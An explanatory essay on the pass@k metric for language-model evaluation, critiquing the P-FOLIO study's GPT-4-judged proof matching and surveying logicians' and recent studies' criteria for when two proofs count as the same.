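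The estimator is correct in expectation because it equals the average score over all 15,504 groups of five samples, where a group scores 1 if it contains a success and 0 if not. Each group is five independent attempts, so its expected score is the true pass@5, and the average has the same expected value. Statisticians call this kind of average over all subsets a U-statistic, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this fact to derive the estimator's variance for large n.

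Chen and colleagues found that the simple formula still underestimated pass@k when n was more than five times k. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a lab using the formula could raise a model's score just by drawing more samples.

### Why the average success rate is not enough

If the model solves problem i with probability p_i on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Pass@k for a benchmark of m problems is the average of these:

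pass@k = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

The average pass@k depends on how success rates are spread across problems. Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 90%, 17% and 0.5%, a mean of 35.8%. With ten samples, the chances of solving them are almost 100%, 84.5% and 4.9%, so the average pass@10 is 63.1%. If all three problems had a success rate of 35.8%, it would be 98.8%.

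The ranking of two models can therefore reverse as k grows. Suppose one model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model leads on pass@1, by 20% to 10%. On pass@10, the first still scores 20%, but the second scores 65.1%. Which model is better depends on the intended use.

At large k, the score depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works this out for success rates that follow a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A small α means many problems have success rates close to zero. For large k, the share of problems still unsolved shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (α = β = 1), the unsolved share is exactly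 1/(k + 1), so reducing it to 1% takes 99 samples per problem. With α = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes about four times as many samples.

### Temperature, and who picks the winner

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, at random but with likelier tokens chosen more often. The temperature setting controls how strongly the choice favors likely tokens. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the likeliest token, so in principle a hundred samples are identical and pass@100 equals pass@1. Higher temperatures produce more variety and more mistakes.

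For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. To see why they differ, suppose a model at a low temperature solves problem A 90% of the time and problem B never, while at a high temperature it solves A 60% of the time and B 3% of the time. Raising the temperature lowers pass@1 from 45% to 31.5%, but raises pass@100 from 50% to about 98%, because the model now has about a 95% chance of solving B at least once in a hundred attempts.

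Published scores for different values of k may therefore come from the same model run at different temperatures. When researchers use one temperature for every k, some of the scores are probably lower than they could be. Liu and colleagues, for example, used 0.8 for k = 1, 5 and 10, which likely lowered their models' pass@1 scores.

Chen and colleagues also describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the unit tests. A user without the tests has to choose some other way. In their experiments, Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single sample. With 100 samples, it solved 44.5% when they kept the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when the oracle chose. Most of the gain from repeated sampling therefore required a way to recognize a correct program.

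Programmers often have part of such an oracle. In APPS, a set of coding-contest problems, each problem comes with three examples of input and output. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per problem, discarded those that failed the examples, and scored one of the remaining samples. This solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, compared with 4.1% for one unfiltered sample and 20.2% when at least one of 100 unfiltered samples had to be correct. A user who wants a proof would also need some way to check it. If they have one, pass@k measures how often a good checker would find a correct proof among k attempts.

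### How large is the error?

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single run. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact variance for a single problem in two cases. For k = 1 it is p(1 − p)/n. For k = n it is (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n), the variance of a single yes-or-no result, because there is only one set of n samples and so nothing to average over. With a success rate of 15% and k = 5, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 50 percentage points if n is 5 and 22 points if n is 20.

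*MaP* (2025) gives an approximation for other values of k:

variance ≈ k² (1 − p)^(2k − 2) × p(1 − p) / n

For the example with n = 20, this gives a standard deviation of 21 points, close to the exact figure. Pass@k doesn't always have a lower variance than a single attempt, although *MaP* concludes that its variance is drastically lower. By *MaP*'s own formula, the variance is about six times that of a single attempt when p = 1%, k = 16 and n = 32. It is this high because successes are rare and a single one moves the estimate for that problem from 0 to 50%.

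Averaging over many problems reduces the error. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates worst-case 95% margins for several benchmarks. With n = 128 and k = 32, the margin is 3.4 points either way for HumanEval and 7.9 points for the 30 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. With n = 32 and k = 16, HumanEval's margin is 5.0 points. The paper recommends that n be at least two to four times k.

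Those margins cover only the randomness in the model's samples. A benchmark is also a small selection from all the problems its designers could have included, and drawing more samples per problem doesn't reduce the error from that selection. If a model would solve half of all such problems, its score on 30 of them could be 18 points too high or too low.

Several groups have proposed ways to estimate pass@k from few samples. Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the success counts for all the problems together, then use it to predict pass@k for values of k larger than the number of samples per problem. On three datasets, their predictions were the closest of the methods they tried to results from 10,000 samples per problem. An older method, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic plot, sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues also pool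 the problems in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, presented at a 2026 workshop. They found it useful in one setting to allow for a separate group of problems that the model never solves. A plain Beta distribution has no such group, so it implies that the model would solve every problem given enough attempts.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, combine up to four Beta distributions to derive 95% confidence intervals for pass@k without further sampling. With 30 problems and five samples each, the intervals for k = 60 are 25 to 30 points wide, partly because they allow for the choice of problems. For all 20 models on one AIME set, the intervals contained the value from 80 samples per problem. This is limited evidence because the 80 samples were on the same 30 problems, so the comparison left out error from the choice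 of problems, one of the two sources of error that the intervals cover. Tironi and colleagues still recommend the standard estimator when there are at least k samples per problem.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) go further in *Don't Pass@k* and propose replacing pass@k with an estimate of the average success rate. Their Bayesian method starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. For a problem with c passes in n samples, the estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so 3 passes in 20 give 18.2%. The method also provides a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, and they advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

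On two sets of competition problems, the study's ranking of eleven models settled into agreement with the ranking by average accuracy over 80 samples after an average of 44 and 27 samples per problem. The best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49. This test favors the study's estimate, which always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. Pass@k measures a different quantity and could rank the models differently even with unlimited data. The study gives good reason to report uncertainty, and to use average accuracy when that is the quantity of interest, but its method doesn't replace pass@k for measuring what a model can do in k attempts.

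### What has to be true of the samples and the test

The pass@k calculation assumes that each sample is an independent draw with the same chance of success. Samples drawn at a low temperature may be nearly identical and still be independent. The assumption fails when one attempt influences the next, for example when the model is given the error message from its last program. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such methods.

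*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cruder mistake of entering the number of unit tests as n and the number of tests passed as c. A single program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although neither program works. In a simulation with three artificial agents, the mistake raised the average score from 4% to 97%.

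Pass@k also needs a test that rarely accepts a broken program, and this matters more as k grows. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but 1% of its broken programs pass the tests. Pass@1 for that problem is 1%, while pass@100 is 63%. EvalPlus, a later version of HumanEval, has extra tests for this reason. In mathematics, the test often checks only the final answer. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* includes a sample that reached the right answer to a geometry problem after making up coordinates that didn't fit the figure.

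Finally, the test has to accept any program that works. Unit tests come close because they check only what a program does, but they can require details that the problem doesn't specify. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of a widely used set of real software problems. It covered the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

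When a test rejects correct solutions, drawing more samples helps only if some correct solutions still pass. If a test requires a particular function name that the problem doesn't give, a model that never guesses the name will fail at any k. A test that requires a match with one human proof can reject a valid chain of reasoning in the same way.

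## What did P-FOLIO find when it sampled up to 20 chains per problem?

GPT-4 matched the human proof on 55.3% of P-FOLIO's problems with one attempt per problem. With 20 attempts, it matched at least once on 66.9%. Han and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each proof followed the human's route, whereas code is checked with unit tests. How much the scores show about the models' reasoning depends on how reliable this judge was and how much the samples varied, and the paper reports little about either.

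### How the experiment worked

The test had three stages for each problem:

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote k proofs.
2. GPT-4, now acting as judge, compared each proof with the human one. It also saw the premises and the conclusion, and had to explain its decision before answering Yes or No.
3. The problem counted as passed if the judge answered Yes for at least one of the k proofs.

Han and colleagues asked the judge, GPT-4, whether the two chains were "semantically similar and follow the same reasoning path to derive the final answer". They didn't define "reasoning path" or ask whether either chain was valid, though GPT-4 might still reject a proof because of a mistake.

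P-FOLIO includes one example of a judgement. The premises are that Simon Hackney belongs to Northwich Victoria FC, that the club is part of the Northern Premier League, and that anyone who belongs to an organization that is part of a group also belongs to the group. The conclusion is that Hackney is a member of the league. One proof takes four numbered lines, and the other takes two sentences. GPT-4 answered Yes, on the grounds that the two differ mainly in how explicitly they spell out the steps.

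That decision is right if a route doesn't depend on wording or step size. But the case is very easy, because both proofs use the same three premises and the other two, about where the club plays, are irrelevant to the conclusion. The example may not include a human proof, since the caption describes both chains as model outputs and both begin with "Reasoning process", a phrase from GPT-4's proof-writing instructions. Han and colleagues print no example in which the judge answered No, and none with two different valid routes, such as the two proofs of the LaLaurie House problem.

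### The scores

| Proofs per problem (k) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.3% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 62.1% | 53.9% |
| 20 | 66.9% | 55.7% |

GPT-4 gained 11.6 points from the 19 extra attempts and GPT-3.5 gained 6.2, so GPT-4's lead grew from 5.8 points to 11.2. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is better at writing proofs that align with human ones, and take this as a sign of stronger logical reasoning. Other results make it likely that GPT-4 did reason better than GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was also the judge, and some of its lead could come from giving higher scores to its own style of writing, which Han and colleagues didn't test.

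### Why did extra attempts help so little?

If every problem had the same 55.3% chance of a match on each attempt, five attempts would be enough for nearly all of them:

1 − (1 − 0.553)^5 = 98.2%

The actual pass@5 was 59.2%, so the chance of a match must have been close to 100% on some problems and close to zero on others. The later scores also support this. After ten attempts, 37.9% of the problems still had no match, and ten more attempts produced one for only about an eighth of those, a chance of about 1.3% per attempt.

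Some of this spread probably comes from the problems themselves. GPT-4 gave the right truth value for most problems whose human proof has one to five steps, about half of those with six to ten, fewer than half of those with 11 to 15, and none of those with 16 or more. A long proof also leaves more room for a model to take a different route from the human one.

The other likely cause is the temperature setting. Han and colleagues say they used temperature 0 for all GPT-4 experiments, which in principle would make all 20 samples identical. Either they used a higher temperature for this experiment without reporting it, or the samples differed only because GPT-4's output can vary even at temperature 0.

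Such accidental variation can be large. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. On a task about putting three objects in order, GPT-3.5 produced the same text all ten times for only 34.8% of the questions. Its median accuracy was 81.6%, but it got 88.8% of the questions right in at least one of the ten runs, which is in effect a pass@10 for answers. On college mathematics, GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, had a median accuracy of 69.0% and got 88.0% of the questions right at least once, though it had almost no room to improve on the object-ordering task.

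In P-FOLIO, going from one attempt to ten added 4.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 6.8 for GPT-4, so accidental variation could account for the whole gain. Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs varied more, so variation between full proofs is quite plausible. They suspect the variation comes from how providers speed up their models, such as by processing several users' requests together. When they ran a small model on their own machines without such shortcuts, its output was the same every time.

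If Han and colleagues used temperature 0, a higher temperature would probably have raised their pass@20 scores, as it raised Codex's pass@100. GPT-4 may also have been an inconsistent judge, in which case a problem could pass because it graded two nearly identical proofs differently.

The paper also doesn't report how many chains the researchers drew per problem, or whether they used Chen and colleagues' estimator or simply drew k chains and looked for a match. It gives no margins of error and doesn't specify the version or temperature of GPT-3.5.

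### Comparison with proofs checked by hand

Han and colleagues inspected one GPT-4 proof per problem by hand. GPT-4 reached the right truth value for 65.2% of the problems and wrote a correct proof for 58.2%. When it answered without writing a proof first, it got only 60.2% of the truth values right.

Among the problems with a wrong answer, P-FOLIO attributes 70% of the failures to not finding the right chain for a complex problem, and only 10% to a wrong derivation at some step. In another 15%, the conclusion was too intricate for the model, and in 5% the model relied on common sense instead of the premises. Another attempt might fix most of these failures, because the model needs to find a chain it missed.

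Han and colleagues don't compare these figures with their pass@k scores, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how many valid proofs the judge rejected. On a single attempt, GPT-4 wrote a correct proof for 58.2% of the problems and matched the human proof on 55.3%. Let V be the share of problems with a valid proof and M the share with a match. R is the share where the judge rejected a valid proof, and F the share where it accepted a faulty one. Then

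M = V − R + F

and so R − F is 2.9 points. If the judge never accepted a faulty proof, it rejected only 5% of the valid ones (2.9/58.2). In that case, taking a different route from the human cost GPT-4 very little.

If the judge accepted some faulty proofs, it must have rejected more valid ones to end up with the same score. We can set a rough upper limit on R by assuming that the judge never accepted a proof with the wrong truth value, which seems reasonable because the prompt mentions the final answer. It could then have accepted only the faulty proofs with a right answer, which make up 7.0% of the total, so R is at most 9.9 points, or 17% of the valid proofs. Even this limit is a little lower than the rejection rates for the strict entailment-tree programs, which ranged from about a fifth to two fifths. The result is believable because a judge that ignores wording and step size should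 do better than those programs.

At k = 20 the comparison is much less informative. The match rate of 66.9% is higher than the share of correct proofs, and even of correct answers, from a single attempt. This is possible because 20 attempts can solve problems that one attempt doesn't. But Han and colleagues don't report how many problems had a valid proof, or even a right answer, among the 20. Each extra proof also gives the judge another chance to accept a faulty one, so some of the increase may come from the judge's errors.

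P-FOLIO does not report either of two checks that would have measured the judge's errors directly. It had already decided by hand which of GPT-4's proofs were valid, so it could have counted how many valid and faulty proofs the judge accepted. It could also have had people decide whether some of the pairs followed the same route.

### A failure that may not be one

The hand inspection relies on the truth values in FOLIO, and some of those are wrong. Han and colleagues print one problem as a case study of GPT-4's faulty reasoning. The conclusion is that a person called Kate has not taken a selfie at the Sagrada Família, and the premises are, lightly reworded:

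1. People who have never left the United States have not been to Europe.
2. Anyone who has traveled to the Iberian Peninsula has been to Europe.
3. All visitors to Barcelona have traveled to the Iberian Peninsula.
4. Anyone who has taken a selfie at the Sagrada Família has been to Madrid.
5. If Kate has either taken a selfie at the basilica or never left the United States, then she has not either visited Barcelona or never left the United States.

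Uncertain is the right answer to the problem as printed. GPT-4 gave that answer, but Han and colleagues give the correct answer as True. Suppose Kate has left the United States, visited Madrid and taken the selfie, but has never been to Barcelona. Then all five premises hold and the conclusion is false. If she took no selfie and everything else stays the same, the premises still hold but the conclusion is true.

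The answer would be True if premise 4 mentioned Barcelona, where the basilica stands, instead of Madrid. Whoever wrote the problem may have named the wrong city by mistake, but GPT-4 received the version with Madrid, since its output repeats the premise. Han and colleagues also say that GPT-4 missed a crucial step about visiting Ibiza, but the printed problem never mentions Ibiza. GPT-4's argument was incomplete because it didn't describe two situations like the ones above, but its answer was correct.

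One example doesn't show how often this happened. But if 8.4% of the truth values in the whole dataset are wrong, the rate Brunello and colleagues found in one part of it, GPT-4's true accuracy could be up to 8 points higher or lower than 65.2%. That possible error is larger than the 2.9-point difference between correct proofs and matches.

### Which problems had a human proof?

The comparison also assumes that the hand inspection and the pass@k test covered the same problems, and there is some reason to doubt this. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) found human-written derivations in the P-FOLIO data for only 871 of 1,434 problems (60.7%). Only three of the 871 have the truth value Uncertain.

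GPT-4's pass@20 of 66.9% is higher than 60.7%, so Han and colleagues can't have run the test on the whole dataset with only these derivations, unless the judge found matches where there was no human proof. They may have left out the problems without a derivation, or used proofs that Ansari and Liza didn't have. The paper mentions 1,430 proofs of 0 to 20 steps, so it may count an empty entry as a proof with no steps.

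The hand inspection covered "all the examples", presumably including Uncertain ones. If the pass@k test left those out, the 58.2% and the 55.3% come from different sets of problems, and the estimate that the judge rejected 5% to 17% of valid proofs no longer holds. GPT-4 may have done better or worse on Uncertain problems than on the rest, but the paper doesn't break the results down by truth value.

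Han and colleagues also don't say whether they used the whole dataset or only the test set. With exactly 20 chains per problem, pass@20 has to be a whole number of problems divided by the total. Neither 66.9% nor 55.7% corresponds to a whole number out of 226, the size of FOLIO's test set, so they either used a different set of problems or drew more than 20 chains for each.

### How sound were the human proofs?

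Ansari and Liza also checked whether the steps in the human proofs follow from the lines the annotators cited. They used a language model, o3-mini, to translate each step into first-order logic and tested the translations with Z3, a program that can decide whether one formula follows from others. They could do this for only 386 of the 871 derivations. Most of the others had formulas that a program couldn't read or that didn't support the stated truth value.

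Of the 386 derivations, 202 (52.3%) passed every check. Most of the problems were in the citations. Of the 1,305 steps tested with Z3, 230 didn't follow from the lines they cited, but 191 of those did follow from the problem's full set of premises. Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to o3-mini's translations and 7 to mistakes in FOLIO's formulas.

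Another 48 steps cited an earlier row that doesn't exist, just as row D11 of the LaLaurie House proof cites a missing D10. So the faults in that printed proof seem fairly typical of the dataset, not just misprints in the paper.

In one of the reasoning errors, the premise is that "As It Was" by Harry Styles is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that it is neither. That is surely true of a 2022 pop song, but it doesn't follow from the premise, which allows one of the two to be true.

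A judge that compares routes will probably overlook a wrong citation, so most of these faults shouldn't have affected the pass@k scores much. A reasoning error is more serious, because any model proof that follows the human proof through that step is invalid. The 21 errors affect at most 21 of the 386 derivations, or 5.4%. The rate could be higher in the derivations that Ansari and Liza couldn't check, since problems with faulty formulas may also have been harder for the annotators.

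### Newer models and the release of the data

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and the version of GPT-4 in these experiments dates from January 2024. *QMFOL* (2026) tested much newer models on computer-generated problems in first-order logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.0% correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 97.4% correctly at its high reasoning setting but only 60.3% with reasoning switched off. Those problems aren't FOLIO's, so the scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 65.2%, but P-FOLIO's results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

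Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the pass@k experiment with newer models. The closest follow-up is *Beyond Correctness*, which used 355 FOLIO problems and ten models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. It took one proof from each model for each problem and checked the steps with a theorem prover, without comparing them with human proofs.

Slow release of the data may be one reason. Han and colleagues promised to make the dataset and code public, but in January 2025 their page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, held only a description and a settings file. In November 2025 they still described the release there as work in progress and invited people to email them. Ansari and Liza had the human proofs by July 2026, but other researchers would also need the sampled proofs and the judge's decisions to check the published pass@k scores.

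Repeating the experiment with a current model would give results that are easier to interpret than the original ones. If nearly all the model's proofs were valid, the judge could accept few faulty ones, and F would be close to zero. Almost every failed match would then come from either a valid proof that took a different route or an error in the reference, and researchers could measure the judge's rejection rate directly.

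## When do two chains count as the same proof, and who can tell?

Han and colleagues had no standard definition of "the same reasoning path" to give GPT-4. Since about 1970, logicians have proposed several tests of whether two proofs are the same, and these tests give different results even for very small proofs. More recent studies measure how much two proofs differ, or ask people and language models to decide whether they are the same.

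### Removing the detours

In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 open problems, and a historian later found a 24th in his notebooks. It is best known as the question of which proof of a theorem is simplest, but *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) points out that it also raises the question of when two proofs are the same. Hilbert wrote that anyone with two proofs of a theorem should keep working until they have derived each from the other, or until it is clear what different conditions and aids the proofs use.

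The logician Dag Prawitz proposed the best-known answer in 1971: two proofs are the same if they have the same normal form. A proof is in normal form when it has no detours. A typical detour is proving a general law and then applying it to a single case, when the argument for the law would have worked on that case directly.

For example, here is a direct proof that the LaLaurie House is not in an urban area:

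1. The house is a creepy haunted house.
2. So it is a mansion house.
3. So it is not in an urban area.

And here is one with a detour:

1. Take any creepy haunted house. It is a mansion house, so it is not in an urban area.
2. So no creepy haunted house is in an urban area.
3. The LaLaurie House is a creepy haunted house, so it is not in an urban area.

We normalize the longer proof by deleting the general law and replacing "any creepy haunted house" with the LaLaurie House. The result is the direct proof, so by Prawitz's definition the two are the same proof.

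All five routes from "the house is creepy" to "the house is not a skyscraper" reduce to the forward route in this way, and so do all 16,796 routes through ten implications.

The complete short proof and P-FOLIO's reference are harder to compare, because only the annotator kept the two halves of the "or" in premise 5 separate all the way to "not a skyscraper". Prawitz's reductions don't turn one proof into the other, but a stronger rule does, by letting later steps move inside the two halves. In *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*, Došen warns that checking whether two proofs are equivalent becomes uncertain once they involve "or" and "not".

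### Why logicians still disagree

Some logicians think normalization merges too many proofs. Došen reports Solomon Feferman's objection that a proof that goes through a general law contains more information than the same proof with the law removed. For instance, P-FOLIO's annotator proved something about every creepy haunted house, but the normal form keeps only what concerns one of them. Prawitz replied that a proof is a series of operations that leads to a result, rather than a collection of sentences.

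Straßburger (2006), in *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs*, also objects that normalizing removes every auxiliary lemma and can turn a one-page proof into one too long for the universe to hold. A working mathematician would hardly accept that the two are the same proof, since much of the work is finding the right lemmas.

Joachim Lambek suggested a different criterion, called generality: relabel the statements in each proof as freely as its rules allow, then compare what the proofs establish. For example, one proof of "if p then p, and if p then p" establishes "if p then p" once and uses it twice, while another establishes it twice separately. The second proof can be relabelled to show "if p then p, and if q then q", but the first can't, because it uses the same result twice. The two proofs are therefore different by Lambek's criterion, even though they have the same normal form.

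*A New Conjecture About Identity of Proofs* (2021) sorts most of the criteria in the literature into these two families, and Došen shows that they agree only for limited fragments of logic. In a later overview, *The Problem of Proof Identity*, Straßburger writes that the question still has no answer and that this has embarrassing consequences, including for software verification, which relies on formal proofs.

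### Five proofs that there are infinitely many primes

*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) treats sameness as a matter of degree. It defines 19 measures of dissimilarity and applies them to five proofs that no finite set contains all the primes. A small program written for the study checked every step of each proof.

- Euclid's proof multiplies all the primes in S and adds 1. The smallest prime factor of the result would have to be in S, so it would divide both the product and the next number, which is impossible.
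- The lemma version uses the same argument, but first proves that every finite set misses some prime and then draws the conclusion from that.
- The finer version spells out why a prime in S divides the product, which Euclid's proof above does in one step.
- Goldbach's proof uses the Fermat numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, no two of which share a prime factor. If S has k primes, then k + 1 Fermat numbers need more primes than S contains.
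- Furstenberg's proof uses topology, the study of open and closed sets. It builds open sets out of arithmetic progressions and shows that if S held every prime, the set containing just 1 and −1 would be open. But every nonempty open set in this topology is infinite.

Nikolaou labelled the lemma and finer versions "the same" as Euclid's proof, Goldbach's proof "similar" and Furstenberg's "very dissimilar". The table gives the similarity to Euclid's proof on five of the measures, each with a maximum of 1.

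| What the measure compares | Lemma version | Finer version | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof trees as written | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Proof trees in normal form | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Links between the conclusion and the lemmas | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Everything the proof depends on | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The missing prime that the proof produces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

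The first two rows use edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other. Before normalization, moving part of Euclid's argument into a lemma takes about as many edits as switching to Furstenberg's topological proof. Normalizing fixes this, because seven reduction steps turn the lemma version into exactly the same tree as Euclid's proof. But even after normalization, Furstenberg's proof is slightly closer to Euclid's than Goldbach's is.

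The links in the third row are a version of Lambek's generality. Both they and the dependencies in the fourth row give the expected order. A proof's dependencies are the lemmas it cites and everything those lemmas depend on, and the dependency score is the Jaccard similarity of two proofs' dependency lists. This score ignores how a proof is organized, so the lemma version scores 1.

Nikolaou suggests that shared dependencies match intuition well because people judge proofs by the concepts they use. That is plausible, since a topological argument has to draw on facts about open and closed sets. But the length of the dependency list also affects the score. The published scores and list sizes imply that Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs each share nine items with Euclid's. Furstenberg's scores lower only because its list has 23 items and Goldbach's has 17. Five proofs are too few to separate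 the effect of different concepts from the effect of a longer list.

### A different proof with the same result

For the last row of the table, Nikolaou ran the proofs as programs. Each program takes a finite list of primes and returns a prime that isn't on the list. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's proof returns 211, which is their product plus 1. Goldbach's proof returns 17, the first Fermat number with a prime factor that isn't on the list.

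Furstenberg's proof also returns 211. It gave the same prime as Euclid's on all 1,024 lists that can be made from the first ten primes, including the empty list. So the two proofs use very different concepts but compute the same thing, which supports the mathematician Idris Mercer's earlier argument that Furstenberg's proof is Euclid's in disguise.

The agreement depends on a choice that the written proof leaves open. Furstenberg's argument uses the fact that an open set contains arbitrarily large numbers, and to run the argument as a program, Nikolaou had to specify which number to pick. The program took the first candidate, the product of the primes plus 1, which is also Euclid's number. With the next candidate, twice the product plus 1, the list 2, 3 gives 13 instead of 7, and the two proofs give different results on every list. The first candidate is the natural one, but someone could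 write the same proof with the other.

### The same comparison in Lean

Nikolaou repeated the study with 19 proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs use Lean's large shared library, Mathlib. Seven show that there are infinitely many primes, six that the square root of 2 is irrational, and six that twice the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1).

Shared dependencies did best again, scoring highest on a list of desirable properties. The average similarity to the base proof was 1.00 for proofs labelled "the same", 0.66 for "similar" ones and 0.45 for "dissimilar" ones, with the finer versions counted separately. The order held for each theorem, but only after averaging the proofs with the same label. The individual scores for the primes theorem are less orderly:

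| Proof compared with Euclid's | Label | Shared dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma version | Same | 1.00 |
| Goldbach | Similar | 0.88 |
| Finer version | Same, in finer steps | 0.71 |
| Furstenberg | Dissimilar | 0.70 |
| Citation of Mathlib's own Euclid-style proof | Similar | 0.66 |
| Euler's argument, by way of a sum that diverges | Dissimilar | 0.33 |

The measure places Furstenberg's topological proof closer to Euclid's than a proof that cites Euclid's own idea from the library. It also ranks the finer version, which differs from Euclid's mainly in spelling out more, below Goldbach's different argument, because the extra step draws on another part of Mathlib. A measure with these errors might help sort a large collection of proofs, but it couldn't reliably show whether two proofs match.

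Normal forms did worse as a test of sameness. None of the three lemma versions had the same normal form as its base proof, although Nikolaou considers each pair the same argument. Lean users mostly write tactics, commands that build parts of a proof automatically, and two tactics that do the same job can build differently structured proofs. Nikolaou also removed detours only within each proof and did not unfold Mathlib's lemmas. Full normalization might have given more of the proofs matching normal forms, but unfolding the whole library isn't feasible.

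Lean's own rule for when two proofs are equal doesn't help either, because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical. All 70 pairs that Nikolaou tested therefore counted as equal.

Step size is an important problem for P-FOLIO, because its annotators had to take small steps and the models didn't. In the small checker, splitting one step of Euclid's proof lowered the similarity of the normal forms from 1 to 0.78 and that of the links from 1 to 0.43. A measure this sensitive would give lower scores to most model proofs because they are less detailed than the reference. Citing a library result is an extreme case, since it puts a whole argument into one step.

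Porto's *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a smaller study unrelated to the FOLIO study of that name, had the same problem. It measured the overlap between the premises of Lean proofs, leaving out routine lemmas. Two different proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 premises. But when Porto's system translated Euclid's and Euler's proofs about primes into Lean, both became a citation of the same Mathlib theorem. Porto concludes that the measure compares formalizations, and that its relation to the ideas behind them is unknown.

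Comparing shared dependencies would also help little with FOLIO's problems, which don't draw on a library. There are only a handful of premises to compare, so the short proof and the reference proof for the LaLaurie House problem would count as identical.

All of Nikolaou's results also depend on the author's own labels of "same", "similar" and "dissimilar". The study includes a survey in which mathematicians would rate 51 pairs of proofs from 1 to 7, but Nikolaou hasn't run it yet.

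### How often do people agree?

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, did ask people. They used ordinary written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and defined two approaches as different if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solver sets up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
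- the point of view, such as using coordinates or reasoning from the figure itself

They prepared 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. They judged that half the pairs used the same approach and half used different ones. Seventeen graduate students, all with a degree in an engineering-related field, labelled the pairs, with two independent labels per pair.

The two labels agreed for 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%, but annotators tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was around 0.6 if the annotators used "same" and "different" about equally often. The students who judged whether entailment trees were valid reached 0.76. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but people might find it easier to agree on validity than on sameness.

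Agreement was 91% for algebra problems and 67% for both geometry and counting and probability. These figures imply that 12 of the 16 disagreements came from geometry and counting and probability problems, which made up fewer than half the pairs. There seems to be no similar study of logic problems, which might be easier or harder than either group.

### How well does a language model do?

Where the annotators disagreed, Lee and colleagues decided the label themselves. They then compared the final labels with the decisions of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, which matched on 85% of the pairs. Only 2 of the model's 12 errors were among the 64 pairs on which both annotators had agreed.

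The other 10 errors must therefore have been among the 16 disputed pairs. GPT-5.2 matched the final label on only 6 of those, which is no better than tossing a coin. This may be weak evidence about the model, since two people had disagreed on these pairs. But it means the overall figure of 85% depends heavily on how many borderline cases a test includes.

A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, also agreed with 85% of the labels but made different errors, so two judges with the same overall score can disagree about which proofs match. It got 57 of the 64 clear pairs right, compared with 62 for GPT-5.2, which implies that it got 11 of the 16 disputed pairs right. With so few pairs, some of this difference could be chance.

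The judge's instructions also affect the result. In early trials, the judge often separated solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or an extra check at the end, so Lee and colleagues listed these differences as irrelevant and told the judge to merge solutions when in doubt. This rule was cautious for their purpose because it made them less likely to overcount distinct approaches. The same rule would be lenient in a test like P-FOLIO's, where a match earns credit.

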